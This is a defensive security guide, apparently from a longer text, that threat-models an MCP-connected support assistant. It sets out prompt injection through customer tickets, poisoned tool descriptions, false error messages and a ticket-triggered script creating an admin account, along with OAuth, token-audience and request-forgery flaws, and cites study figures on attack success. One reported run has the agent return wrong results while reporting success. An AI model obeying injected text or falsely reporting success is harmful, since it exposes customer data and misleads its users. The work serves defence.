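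An attacker who knows the markers may also put a fake closing marker in a ticket, so that the text after it appears to be outside the untrusted part. Generating a new, unpredictable marker for each result makes this harder, but the model may still follow an attacker's instructions despite the markers.

In the Azure DevOps case, Microsoft's developers had to add the markers to each tool separately, and they missed one that returned text outsiders could write. The host is a better place to add them because all results pass through it, so a new tool can't skip the step.

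Marking does little against tool poisoning. The model has to follow tool definitions to use the tools, so the host can't label them as text to ignore.

### Asking the user

In the Azure DevOps test, the researchers had turned off approval prompts. A person who saw that the agent was about to start a job in another project during a code review might well have refused, so prompts can help stop calls that clearly don't belong to the task.

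Approval prompts are weaker against small changes. If a poisoned definition alters one argument in an update that the engineer requested, the prompt shows the right tool, the right customer and one wrong value. Attackers who know that a person will review the call can design it to fit the task. The ticket attack could request the record of a company with a similar name, which an engineer might take for the customer's other account.

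Approval fatigue gets worse as an agent does more work. If the engineer handles 40 tickets a day and each needs four tool calls, asking about every call would produce 160 approval prompts a day, nearly all for harmless actions.

Asking only before a reply leaves the company would reduce this to 40. The prompt could show the full reply and list the customers whose records the assistant had read, so that a second name would stand out. This seems a better use of the engineer's attention, but the studies by Wang and colleagues and by Hao and Tan measured only what models and tools did, so they give no estimate of how many attacks an engineer, attentive or tired, would catch.

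This control doesn't work when the assistant runs automatically. If a new ticket starts it, no engineer is there to answer the prompt, so the team has to rely on limits that don't need a person.

### Removing one link

Filters, markers and prompts all try to make an attack fail while leaving its path open. The alternative is to make sure that private data, untrusted text and an outgoing channel are never all available in the same task. The support company could remove any of the three:

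| Link removed | Change to the assistant | What the engineer loses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | While a ticket is open, the database server returns only its author's record, and the files server is off | Comparisons with other accounts; help with local documents | The customer misuses their own record |
| Untrusted text | A separate session reads the ticket and passes on only a customer number and a problem type from a fixed list | Details of unusual problems | The ticket leads to the wrong problem type |
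| Outgoing channel | The assistant drafts replies, and the engineer sends them | Automatic replies | The engineer sends a harmful draft without reading it |

Software outside the model has to enforce each limit. In the first row, the host should take the customer number from the ticket's account data, not from its text, because the ticket's author could type another company's number in the text. In the second row, ordinary code should reject any value that isn't on the list. If the first session could pass on a free-text summary, that summary could include an instruction from the ticket.

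*Beyond Plain MCP* includes a simple version of this approach. When the agent had access to only about 2.4 tools per task, none of the 108 attacks succeeded, mostly because the tools the attacker needed weren't available, which an attacker can't change by rewording a ticket.

Attackers can target the selection of tools, though. When *Beyond Plain MCP* used a language model to choose the tools for each task, one poisoned description got the attacker's tool selected in 39 out of 39 tasks. Two milder versions never worked. The company should instead have a person write a fixed list of tools for each type of task in advance. This takes some effort, and the list will occasionally leave out a tool the engineer needs.

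Teams also tend to miss outgoing channels, which an attacker will look for if the reply tool is closed. A search query goes to the ticket vendor, so the model could reveal private data through a tool that appears only to read. Text that the model saves through the files server passes through a stranger's code, which can reach the internet. If the host displays images from web addresses in the assistant's answers, an image's address can carry data to the website's owner.

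Checks on the server can block some attacks through a channel but not all of them. Hao and Tan traced one run in which an address from an attacker's image became the destination of a tool call, and a hardened version of the server blocked the call. They recommend lists of permitted values for such arguments. A list would stop the assistant from sending a customer's data to an address not on it, but would not stop the ticket attack, which needs no new address.

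How much usefulness an agent loses from such restrictions depends on its work. A code-review agent usually doesn't need to start jobs or read wikis in other projects, so removing those tools from the Azure DevOps example would have little effect on its usefulness. A support assistant needs both tickets and customer records. For the example agent, limiting database reads to the records of the ticket's author is probably the best place to start, because most tickets concern only that customer's account. For the few tickets that need more data, the engineer can open a separate task without the ticket in its context.

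## Threats to credentials, permissions and network access

Limiting the assistant to the records of a ticket's author works only if the database server can identify whose request it is handling and block access to all other records, which depends on credentials and network rules. These also need separate attention because an attacker with a stolen token can often bypass the model.

### Whose authority a call uses

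The model has no authority of its own. Every call it requests relies on a credential that belongs to a person or a program:

| Call | Credential | Whose authority the call uses |
|---|---|---|
| The files server opens a document | None beyond the engineer's login to the laptop | The engineer's |
| The ticket server sends a reply | A token that the engineer obtained by signing in | The engineer's, within the token's limits |
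| The database server changes a record | The server's own database account | The server's, whichever employee made the request |

The database account is the most worrying. It needs enough permission for anything any engineer might do, and the database logs every query under the same account name. The customer whose ticket led to a query doesn't appear anywhere.

Credentials on the laptop can also leak between local servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Secure Practices for Using MCP Servers* warns that setup guides usually put keys in a plain-text configuration file, which every local server can read. The files server could therefore take another server's key without making a tool call.

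Some configuration files that contain credentials end up public on GitHub. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026) reports a study by Hush Security of about 82,000 configuration files. Of the places where a credential could go, 12% contained what looked like a real one. About a quarter of those credentials were of a type with broad access and no expiry date. Hush didn't test whether any still worked. Deleting a key from a file leaves it in the earlier versions that GitHub keeps, so the owner has to replace the key.

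### Signing in to a remote server

OAuth lets the engineer give the assistant limited access to a service without giving it a password. The assistant receives an access token instead, and the service accepts the token until it expires. For the ticket server, the process goes like this:

1. The client contacts the ticket server without a token. The server refuses and points to a document that names its authorization server, the vendor's login service.
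2. The client fetches the login service's description, which lists the address of its sign-in page and the address where clients collect tokens.
3. The client identifies itself. Under dynamic client registration, it signs up on the spot. The newer method is a client ID metadata document, a web page that describes the client and whose address serves as its identifier.
4. The client creates a one-time secret and opens the sign-in page in the engineer's browser. The link contains a value derived from the secret, the name of the server the token is for, a return address and the permissions the client wants, which OAuth calls scopes.
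5. The engineer signs in and approves. The login service sends the browser to the return address with a short-lived authorization code.
6. The client sends the code and the one-time secret to the token address and receives an access token. It may also receive a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens later.
7. The client attaches the access token to each request. The ticket server checks that the token is valid, was issued for this server and covers the action.

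An intercepted code is useless without the one-time secret, known as Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE).

MCP did not require authentication at first. Its specification added OAuth in March 2025, and Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not follow the newer rules. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 41% offered their tools to anyone who connected, 30% used OAuth and 29% used a fixed key. Most of the open servers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 of a company's internal customer records.

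The researchers also tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each. They could test only servers that let a new client register itself, so the result may not hold for the rest.

### A confused deputy at a server that relays sign-ins

Many companies already had a login service when they added an MCP server, and it usually wasn't built for clients that register themselves. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of 660 authorization servers allowed self-registration. In a common workaround, the MCP server registers any client that asks, then passes the user on to the company's login service. The login service treats all these clients as one because it communicates only with the MCP server.

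Suppose the ticket server works this way. An attacker could then get a token in the engineer's name:

1. The engineer connects the assistant and approves it. The login service leaves a cookie in the browser to record that the engineer has approved the relay.
2. The attacker registers a client with the relay and gives a return address that they control.
3. The attacker sends the engineer a link that starts a sign-in for this client.
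4. The engineer clicks the link. The login service finds the cookie and skips the approval page.
5. The relay issues an authorization code and sends it to the attacker's return address.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and uses the ticket tools as the engineer.

The relay is the confused deputy, because it applies the engineer's approval to a client the engineer has never heard of. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the sign-in and holds the one-time secret. The attack doesn't use prompt injection, so even a perfectly cautious model wouldn't stop it.

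Obsidian demonstrated the attack on the payment company Square's MCP server, where a single click was enough to expose a merchant's transactions and bank details. Square's relay had its own approval page, but the attacker approved the request themselves, copied the link to the next step and sent it to the victim. Square responded by restricting return addresses, but only for new registrations, so clients that attackers had already registered still worked.

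CIRCL's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* and Mondoo's *GHSA-rww4-4w9c-7733* describe similar flaws in how FastMCP, a library for building servers, relayed sign-ins to Microsoft and GitHub. In the measurement study, 81 of the 119 servers relayed access to another service, though the flaws may be less widespread.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires relays to ask for separate approval for each client. The approval page must show the client's name, the scopes and the return address. The relay must also tie the approval to the browser used to give it, which would have blocked the attack on Square. An attacker who controls another site under the same domain may be able to bypass this check by planting a cookie, so the guidance also requires a type of cookie that only the exact site can set.

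### A token at a service it was not issued for

A token normally names the service it is for, called its audience in OAuth. A server that accepts a token without checking the audience creates a security risk, and the risk is greater if the server then passes the token on.

For example, suppose the company adds a room-booking server that uses the same login service as the database server:

1. The engineer signs in to the booking server and gets a token for it.
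2. The booking server writes the token to a log, and an attacker finds it there.
3. The attacker sends the token to the database server, which checks the signature and expiry date but not the audience.
4. The database server forwards the token unchanged to the company's billing service, which assumes that the database server has checked it.

A leak from a system that only books rooms now gives access to billing. The billing log would show the engineer's name but perhaps nothing about the database server, so an investigator would have trouble tracing the request.

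The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to name the target server when they request a token, and servers to reject tokens issued for other servers. Software doesn't always comply. GCVE's *GHSA-5H2M-4Q8J-PQPJ* (2026) describes how FastMCP ignored the server the client named and issued the token for a more general address, which made it reusable across servers. One server that Obsidian tested issued tokens containing the user's access key for the system behind it, so an attacker could bypass the MCP server.

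An agent's software can also send credentials to the wrong host. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package*, the official MCP Python SDK used to follow redirects to any host and forward custom headers, which could include an API key.

### Scopes wider than the task

Nobody has to break a rule for a token to become too powerful:

1. The ticket server advertises every scope it supports, including reading tickets, sending replies and exporting the whole archive.
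2. Its first refusal doesn't state which scope the client needs, so the client requests them all.
3. The engineer, who wants to read one ticket, approves the full list.
4. The token later leaks from a log, and the attacker exports the archive.

The second step follows the official guidance. Clients should request every advertised scope when the server doesn't indicate which ones are needed, because a general-purpose client can't judge which ones matter. Servers, however, shouldn't advertise all their scopes. How much access the token grants therefore depends mainly on how carefully the vendor chooses which scopes to advertise, and the support company's best chance to notice excessive access is on the approval page.

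Scopes also accumulate. Under the guidance, a client that needs a new permission requests it along with all the permissions it requested before, to keep its existing access. An assistant that sends one reply in the morning may still be able to send them in the afternoon, when it only needs to search. A host can avoid this by keeping separate tokens for reading and sending, though the engineer will have to approve more often.

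### A server induced to fetch internal addresses

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is an attack that makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. The server can often reach the company's internal systems even when the attacker can't.

Suppose the company has moved the files server to its cloud account, and one of its tools saves a web page as a document:

1. A customer's ticket gives a web address for a log file.
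2. The model passes the address to the files server's tool.
3. The address redirects to the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal service that can give temporary credentials to programs on the same machine.
4. The files server fetches the credentials and returns them as the contents of the document.
5. The credentials are now in the model's context, and a reply to the customer could carry them out.

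A firewall at the edge of the network wouldn't stop the request in step 3, because the request starts inside. Checking the address can also fail, because a domain name can lead to a harmless address when the server checks it and an internal one when the server connects. The server should look up the name once, check the result, connect to that same result and repeat the check for every redirect.

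A malicious server can attack the client. During sign-in, the client fetches several addresses supplied by the server, any of which could be internal. This matters most when the host runs in a data centre. OSV's *CVE-2026-45609* records that a security library for Spring AI, a framework for Java applications, lacked the protections that MCP's guidance requires for these fetches. The Python kit had a less obvious version of the problem, in which a tool's output schema could make the client open a web address or a local file.

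Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each fixed a request forgery flaw in their MCP servers. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, reported all five flaws.

Google's case has the best public evidence. Google's advisory rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10 and credits Mohiuddin. The fix checks address ranges and guards against domain names whose address changes between check and use. The details about JPMorgan come from Mohiuddin, who says the bank's server had two tools for fetching content, one that checked each domain against an approved list and one that fetched anything. The bank had evidently considered the danger, but its check covered only one tool. Outbound network rules avoid this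 problem because they apply to the whole server.

Mohiuddin predicted in May that unrelated teams would make this mistake, and he considers the five fixes proof that the problem is structural. The fixes support his view, but they don't show how common the flaw is, because he was looking for it. Web developers were also making the same mistake long before MCP.

### Updating the threat model for the July 2026 revision

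A threat model describes a particular version of a system. When the protocol changes, the team can check which arrows in the data-flow diagram each change affects. A threat that the new version fixes should come off the list only when both ends of the connection use that version. Each new piece of data needs a row in the data-flow table that lists who could write it.

The table applies this to the July 2026 revision of MCP:

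| Change | Threat it removes or reduces | Threat it adds or moves | Has anyone demonstrated it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protocol sessions | Use of a stolen session ID to act as another user | Developers must tie unfinished work to its owner themselves | The old threat was a real flaw in the Python kit |
| Issuer validation | A client sending one login service's code to another | The threat remains if the login service doesn't name itself in its response | Cycode tested a closely related attack on the Python kit |
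| Credentials bound to their issuer | Use of a client's credentials at the wrong login service | Registrations saved by older software may have no issuer attached | Yes, in the same test |
| Routing headers | Gateway errors in reading the message body | A header that names one tool while the body names another; secrets copied into headers | Akamai describes both but reports no test |
| State handles passed through the model | State hidden in the connection, where the log of tool calls doesn't show it | Guessed, stolen or planted handles | Akamai illustrates it but reports no test |
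| Interactive apps | None | Harmful scripts and fake forms inside the assistant's window | Akamai illustrates it but reports no test |

The issuer is the login service that issued a code or credential, and validating it prevents a mix-up attack. *Hardening OAuth in the newest 2026-07-28 MCP Release Candidate* (DeCock, 2026) describes how the attack works. A user starts to sign in at a login service that the attacker controls, which redirects the browser to a legitimate login service, where the user approves the request. The client receives a genuine code from the legitimate service but still treats the attacker's service as the issuer, so it sends the code there. PKCE does not prevent this, because the client sends the one-time secret along with the code.

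Under the new rules, the honest login service should include its name with the code, and the client must compare that name with the one it expected. The client can't make this check if the service leaves out its name, which the rules still allow. DeCock expects a later version of the rules to make including the name compulsory.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers present the revision mainly as a way to make servers easier to run at scale, but they say it also fixes the mix-up vulnerability. Developers who need to keep state between calls can have a tool return a handle, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back in the next call. The maintainers found that this worked better than hidden session state.

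Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, written for the network company Akamai before the final release, agree that session theft through the protocol goes away. They warn that developers now have to build the protection that sessions used to provide. The warning is fair, but Akamai sells security for such systems. The article also credits the revision with some older work, such as mandatory PKCE, which MCP had required since March 2025. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, more modestly describes the changes as clarifying established practice.

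The session threat was real, though awkward to exploit. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* reports that servers built with the Python kit accepted any request with a known session ID, even if the request's token belonged to someone else. The IDs were random, so an attacker first had to find one, for instance in a log. Servers that kept no sessions weren't vulnerable, which supports the maintainers' decision to remove sessions.

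The risk from a handle depends on how the server uses it. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that anyone who can read or insert a handle in the conversation can exploit it, but this is true only if the server treats the handle as proof of identity, which the official guidance forbids. A well-designed server stores each handle with the user who created it and checks the user's token on every call. If a customer's malicious ticket tricks the assistant into revealing another user's handle on such a server, the customer still can't use it from their own account.

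The ownership check still has a gap when the engineer has two draft replies open, each with its own handle. A malicious ticket could lead the model to put one customer's details into the other customer's draft, and the check would pass because both handles belong to the engineer. To prevent this, the server would also need to tie each draft to one ticket.

Developers do leave such checks out. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-52869* lists a separate flaw in the Python kit, where experimental code for long-running tasks did not check authorization. This makes Akamai's warning more believable, although it isn't an attack on handles.

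Interactive apps are panels that a server supplies and the host displays, such as a form for closing a ticket. The host must run them in a restricted frame, which limits what a harmful script can reach, but a fake password box inside the frame could still fool the engineer. The support company can leave these panels switched off until it needs them.

The update for the example agent starts with a list of versions. Zuplo, a company that sells API gateways, checked version 1.29.0 of the Python kit in July and found that it used the November 2025 revision and had no issuer validation. A host built on that version would have gained little from the new rules, even if the ticket vendor had upgraded on the first day.

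### The credential flaw in the official Python kit

In September 2026, a flaw in the official Python kit showed how far software can lag behind its specification. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes the maintainers' advisory and a test by Cycode, the security firm that reported the flaw. Applied to the example agent, the attack would work like this:

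1. The assistant holds credentials for the ticket vendor's login service, and the engineer also connects it to a remote server run by an attacker.
2. The client looks up where to sign in. The attacker's server supplies a description that names the vendor's login service but gives the attacker's address for collecting tokens.
3. The engineer sees the vendor's genuine sign-in page and approves.
4. The client sends the authorization code, the PKCE secret and its own long-lived client secret to the attacker.
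5. The attacker presents them to the real login service and receives a valid token.

Cycode carried out the full exchange in its test. Two other sign-in methods in the kit, meant for programs that run unattended, don't need step 3. The advisory rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for these methods and 6.5 for the interactive one. The flaw doesn't affect local servers that use standard input and output.

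An OAuth standard already required clients to check that a login service's description matched the service they had asked about. felixbillieres, a security researcher, had reported the same kind of weakness by March 2026, but the report was closed as a duplicate. The fixes came out on 7 September. Version 2 of the kit had added code for handling issuers, yet versions 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 were still vulnerable. Software that claims to support the July revision therefore still needs testing, because the claim doesn't rule out the threat.

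Upgrading to version 1.30.0 or 2.2.0 fixes the interactive method. For the unattended methods, according to the advisory, upgrading "changes nothing" until the developer specifies which login service the credentials belong to. Version 1.30.0 issues a warning about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default. Teams also need to delete saved client registrations once, because the old ones don't record which login service issued them. If a client may have connected to an untrusted server, the team should replace the client's secret and cancel its tokens.

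A team can check its own host by setting up a harmless test server that names the wrong login service. A safe client will refuse to continue.

### Asana and data from other tenants

A server can return another organisation's data even when sign-in works correctly, as happened with Asana's AI features in 2025. The Coalition for Secure AI says up to 1,000 enterprises were affected. That is an upper limit on how many organisations the flaw could have exposed, and the number whose data somebody read may be far lower.

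A server shared by several organisations has to restrict every lookup to the caller's organisation, which it should identify from the verified token. If it relies on an argument filled in by the model instead, a wrong value may expose another organisation's records. Both rules also apply to anything the server stores for later, including caches and state handles.

Narrower scopes might not have helped Asana's customers, because the other tenants were using valid accounts. The support company can limit what it puts in tickets and ask the ticket vendor how it tests for leaks between tenants.

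### Limiting what each credential can do

Token exchange is the main alternative to passing a token through. The database server exchanges the engineer's token at the company's login service for a new one that names the engineer but works only at the database. The database can then apply the engineer's own permissions and record the right name in its log. This takes some work because the login service and the database both have to support it. An attacker could still use a malicious ticket to exploit any of the engineer's permissions.

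Scopes should be narrow and access tokens short-lived. A token that can only search tickets and expires in ten minutes is of little use to a thief. A stolen refresh token may let the thief keep getting new access tokens, so refresh tokens need at least as much protection as passwords. The example in Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* has separate scopes for reading and writing and lets the user untick either one before approving.

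The database needs the same separation. The company could give its server two database accounts, one that can only read and one that can change a few named fields, such as a licence's expiry date. Most tasks would use only the read-only account. Even if the server has a bug, the database itself rejects any change the account isn't permitted to make. Log entries under the second account are also easy to find.

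Outbound network rules limit request forgery and some leaks. The database server needs to reach the database and the login service, and probably nothing else. A cloud-hosted files server may need no internet access. If a server has to fetch web pages, the company can send its requests through a proxy that blocks internal addresses. These rules don't stop data from leaving through an approved destination, so an attacker could still use the reply tool to send data out.

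### Policy checks at a gateway, and what they miss

A gateway is a program that sits between clients and tool servers and can block individual calls. It gives a company one place to check tokens, limit the number of calls and enforce rules about arguments. For example, it could reject any database query for a customer other than the ticket's author, if the host sends it the author's identity.

Since the July revision, each HTTP request has included the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block the write tool without reading the rest of the message. It can't enforce the customer rule that way, because the customer number is normally in the body. Servers can copy an argument into a header, but Akamai warns that every proxy and log along the route may then record it. If a gateway relies on headers, the server must reject any request whose header and body don't match, because an attacker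 could otherwise label a write as a search.

Some activity never reaches the gateway. The files server exchanges messages with the host on the laptop, so a network gateway has nothing to inspect. Nor can the gateway inspect a script that runs inside an interactive panel, at least until the script makes a network call. An engineer might also connect the assistant directly to a new remote server, which the company can prevent only by blocking routes around the gateway.

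A gateway can't detect what a server does after accepting a call. The server might copy an email to a third party, as postmark-mcp did, or fetch an internal address. Outbound network rules on the server are a better defence against both.

The model's reason for making a tool call is the hardest thing to check. A query for another customer's record looks the same whether the engineer asked for a comparison or malicious text in a ticket triggered it. The gateway can only apply rules about what each type of task may do, and some legitimate requests will violate those rules.

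Finally, the gateway is a new target. Doyensec's *The MCP AuthN/Z Nightmare* (2026) points out that gateways can alter messages and may have flaws that let callers bypass their policies. A gateway may also hold tokens for everyone in the company. If it connects to a server as one shared client, each request needs to identify the user behind it, or the server may mix up users' sessions. The threat model diagram should therefore show the gateway as a separate component, and the asset list should include the tokens it holds.

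## Threats from running code that the agent writes

A gateway can check a tool call because the call arrives as a separate message with its arguments filled in. In code-execution mode, the model writes a program that makes the calls, and many of the arguments don't exist until the program runs. The company then has to decide where to check the calls, what the program may access and what happens when it fails.

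### Why developers let agents write programs

Developers adopted this mode mainly to save tokens (the units of text that a model processes, not access tokens). Direct tool calling uses many tokens because every tool definition and result passes through the model. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025) describes an agent that copies the transcript of a sales meeting from one service to another. The transcript passes through the model twice, which can add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting.

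Anthropic's approach presents each tool as a code file in a folder. The model opens only the files it needs and writes a program that moves a transcript directly from one tool to another. Anthropic says loading only the needed tools cuts token use in its example from 150,000 to 2,000.

Cloudflare, which runs a network for websites and applications, had published a similar design that September. In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai turn the tool definitions into a programming interface and give the model a single tool that runs code. They suggest models handle this better because their training data contains far more real code than tool calls.

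Both companies have since developed the idea further. Anthropic's *Advanced tool use* introduced it to developers as Programmatic Tool Calling. Anthropic's current documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, reports that in internal tests on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, billed input tokens fell by about 38% with no change in accuracy. On a customer-service benchmark where each turn needs only one or two calls, the cost rose by about 8% and the scores stayed the same.

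Answering one ticket at a time is much more like the second test. The support company could therefore use code-execution mode only for bulk work, such as searching last month's tickets, and avoid its risks the rest of the time.

Cloudflare has also moved code mode onto servers. In a later post, *Code Mode*, Carey describes an MCP server that covers more than 2,500 Cloudflare operations with two tools, one for finding operations and one for executing code. The two tools' definitions take about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.17 million if every operation had its own tool. According to Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026), code mode is on by default in its portals, which put several MCP servers behind one address.

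*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared direct tool calling with scripts that call the tools, using three OpenAI models on tasks from 10 MCP servers. On average, scripts needed fewer tokens, turns and less time, and the quality of the work was similar in most cases. Scripts did worse on some tasks involving three servers because they left out a step that direct tool calling might have recovered.

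### Twenty calls and one script

Suppose the engineer asks which of 20 customers have expired licences. With direct tool calling, the model requests 20 lookups and reads 20 records. In code-execution mode, it writes one loop, and the sandbox sends the same 20 lookups to the database server. The server receives identical requests, but the host can lose most of its chances to check them:

| Check | Twenty direct calls | One script | How to keep the check |
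|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tool allowed? | The host reads the tool's name before each call | The host may see only a request to run code | Check each call as it leaves the sandbox |
| Are the arguments allowed? | The host has the actual values | The script may copy or calculate them while it runs | Check the values when the script makes the call |
| Does a person agree? | Up to 20 prompts | One prompt, before the script has fetched anything | Pause the script before calls that change or send something |
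| Does a result look wrong? | The model reads every record | The model reads only what the script prints | Test the records with ordinary code |
| Can someone stop halfway? | Yes, between calls | Only by stopping the script | Limit the running time and the number of calls |
| What happened? | The log has 20 entries | The log may have one entry, for the script | Log every call with the script's identifier |

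The engineer can't judge the arguments by reading the script, because a line that looks up the customer number in each ticket is the same whether that number belongs to the ticket's author or to another company.

Scripts have one security advantage over direct tool calling. The 20 records contain text that customers wrote, and direct tool calling puts all of it into the model's context. A script that prints only customer numbers and expiry dates keeps that text out. However, the model might have the script print a whole record to see how the data is laid out, which would put that record's customer text into the context.

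### Checking calls as they leave the sandbox

Under Anthropic's current design, a script pauses at every tool call. Anthropic's service sends the call to the developer's program, which carries it out and returns the result so the script can continue. The host therefore handles all 20 lookups itself and can apply the same rules as before. Each call also carries a label identifying the script that made it.

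A script stops waiting for a result after about four minutes. If the engineer takes longer to answer an approval prompt, the script gets an error and the model typically retries the call. Developers can mark a tool for direct calls only, but Anthropic describes the model as "guided" by this setting. A host that relies on it should check the label and reject calls from a script.

The design excludes tools that Anthropic's service reaches through its own MCP connector. To use the design with all three servers, the support company would have to run the MCP clients in its own host, which is also the best place for the checks.

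Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a way to wait much longer for approval. When a script reaches a call that needs approval, the runtime (the software that runs the script and connects it to tools) records the call and ends the run. If the engineer approves, the runtime restarts the script from the beginning. It normally supplies the recorded results of earlier calls instead of repeating them, then carries out the approved call. If the new run requests a different tool or different arguments at any point in the recorded sequence, it fails, so a script can't get approval for one update and then make another.

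Rejecting a call ends the script but doesn't undo the calls before it. The runtime can reverse an earlier call only if the developer has written code to undo it, and that isn't possible for a reply that a customer has already read.

In *DADL*, Dunkel (2026) proposes rules based on what each tool does. Every tool has a label such as "read", "write" or "dangerous", and the runtime checks each call against the tool's label and the user's role. If a script labelled "read" calls a dangerous tool, the runtime checks that call separately and can refuse it. Dunkel, whose company is behind the format, warns that existing logs and approval screens must also change to show these inner calls. The checks depend on correct labels, so a deletion tool mislabelled "read" would pass.

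These methods all depend on the company controlling the point where calls leave the sandbox. With a server like the one Carey describes, the script runs on the server, and only the request to execute code and the result are visible to the host. The main limit on the script is then the permissions the user granted when signing in.

A portal can create a similar gap. Suppose the company's gateway sits between the host and a portal and blocks the database's write tool by name. In code mode, each request names the portal's code tool instead, so the rule never applies. The company would have to enforce the rule in the portal or between the portal and the database server.

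### From finding a tool to returning a result

Felendler and colleagues divide a run in code-execution mode into four phases. The model first looks for relevant tools, often by reading the names of files in a folder. It then writes a program, the sandbox runs it, and the model checks the result. If the program fails, the model reads the error message and writes a new version, until the program works or the agent reaches a retry limit.

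The paper's threat model has three levels of trust. Everything the model reads is untrusted, including tool files, user requests, tool results and error messages. The sandbox is trusted only as long as its isolation works. Only the agent's own control software, which is outside the generated program, is fully trusted. The paper doesn't list the generated program under any level, but its proposed defences treat the program as untrusted.

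Using MAESTRO's layers, they identify sixteen classes of attack. The last six describe what a harmful program could do once it is running, so they are effects rather than a fifth phase. The examples in the table apply the classes to the support engineer's assistant:

| Phase | Class of attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding tools | Instructions in file or folder names | A file name in the tool folder changes the model's plan |
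| Finding tools | Misleading tool names | A tool that sounds like a search also changes records |
| Writing the program | Hostile text in the context | A ticket leads the model to write a script that reads other customers' records |
| Writing the program | Hostile error messages | A false error changes the next version of the script |
| Running the program | Tool results that alter the program's flow | The script executes text from a ticket as code |
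| Running the program | Tool results placed in commands | A customer's company name changes the meaning of a database query |
| Running the program | Disguised or delayed instructions | Text looks harmless until the script decodes it |
| Returning the result | False values | A wrong expiry date makes the script skip a customer |
| Returning the result | Malformed results | An unexpected field makes the script misread a record |
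| Returning the result | False permissions | A result wrongly describes the engineer as an administrator |
| Effects | Execution of new code | The script builds more code from a document and runs it |
| Effects | Use of system functions | The script starts another program |
| Effects | Data leaks | The script sends customer records to an outside address |
| Effects | Access to forbidden files | The script opens the engineer's login keys |
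| Effects | Exhausted resources | An endless loop uses up the laptop's memory |
| Effects | Attempts to escape | The script looks for a weakness in the sandbox |

The list mixes causes with effects, so one attack can fall into several classes. For example, if a ticket leads the agent to write a script that leaks data, the attack belongs in at least two.

### Four attacks on a database server

To test the threat model, Felendler and colleagues built a server for a database of people and the doors they can open. They tried one attack from each phase with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1:

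1. An instruction in a tool file led the model to reverse a condition in the user's query. When the user asked who could open door C, the agent returned people with access to other doors and reported success.
2. A tool's description required the model to refresh the session after connecting, but refreshing it cancelled the connection. Each script failed, and the agent kept writing new ones.
3. A lookup tool returned the wrong person's passkey. The script used it in a valid query and listed the wrong person's doors.
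4. A tool returned a correct description of the database, then raised a false error that contained an instruction. The next script created an administrator account with access to every door before it ran the user's query.

None of these attacks involved escaping the sandbox, because every script used tools the agent had permission to call. The second attack should be easy to contain, since the retry limit that Felendler and colleagues include in their description of the mode would end the loop.

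The last two attacks don't fit the classes that Felendler and colleagues assign to them. They classify the third as a tool result that changes a command's structure, but the passkey was a false value that left the query's structure unchanged. They classify the fourth under false permissions, although it works through a hostile error message. The classification affects the choice of fix, because checking permissions in tool results wouldn't stop an instruction in an error message.

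### Do these attacks need generated code?

Felendler and colleagues say the first two attacks affect both modes and the last two affect only code-execution mode. They argue that with direct tool calling, an error is only feedback and can't lead the agent to change anything. But the error still enters the model's context, and the model can respond by requesting the tool that creates accounts.

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested false errors on agents that called real MCP tools step by step. The attacks succeeded in 39.2% of tests on average across ten models, ranging from 1.3% for GPT-5 to 85.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *VIGIL* (2026) proposes a defence for agents that use tools and includes 150 test cases in which a false error directs the agent to another tool as a way to recover.

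The wrong passkey would also work with direct tool calling. The model would request one person's passkey, receive another's and use it in the next query, because a string of letters and digits doesn't show whose it is. If the tool also returned the owner's name, direct tool calling might have an advantage, because the model could notice the wrong name, while a script would ignore it unless the model had included a check for it.

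Code-execution mode can still make the fourth attack worse. The revised script can create the account, grant it access and answer the original question in a single run, which the host may start automatically as a retry. With direct tool calling, a host that requests approval before every change gives the user two chances to stop the attack, but this advantage is lost if the host never requests approval.

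The claim that code execution brings a "vastly expanded attack surface" also needs better measurements. In the small *Beyond Plain MCP* pilot, slightly fewer attacks succeeded when the agent wrote scripts than when it called tools directly. This result doesn't show that scripts are safer or suggest that they are far more dangerous.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models. Felendler and colleagues say success rates were consistent across the two and blame the architecture rather than the models, but they report neither the rates nor the number of trials. The wide range that Zhang and colleagues found suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal, at least for false errors. Even GPT-5, which resisted almost all of those errors, followed about 49% of instructions in poisoned tool descriptions.

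Anthropic's newest models resisted poisoned tool definitions much better than its older ones, but that result doesn't show how they would respond to an error while rewriting a script. Felendler and colleagues have published their attack scripts and modified servers, so another team could repeat the four attacks on current models and report every trial.

### Static checks and model-based gates

Felendler and colleagues propose defences before, during and after each run:

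- **Before the run,** a language model separate from the agent examines the tool files and stops the process if they seem to contain instructions. A static check then inspects the generated program without running it, looking for dangerous constructs such as functions that execute text as code.
- **During the run,** a sandbox restricts what the program can reach, and monitoring software stops it if it uses too much time or memory.
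- **After the run,** a separate model compares the result and any error message with the user's request. It blocks suspicious text before the agent's main model can read it.

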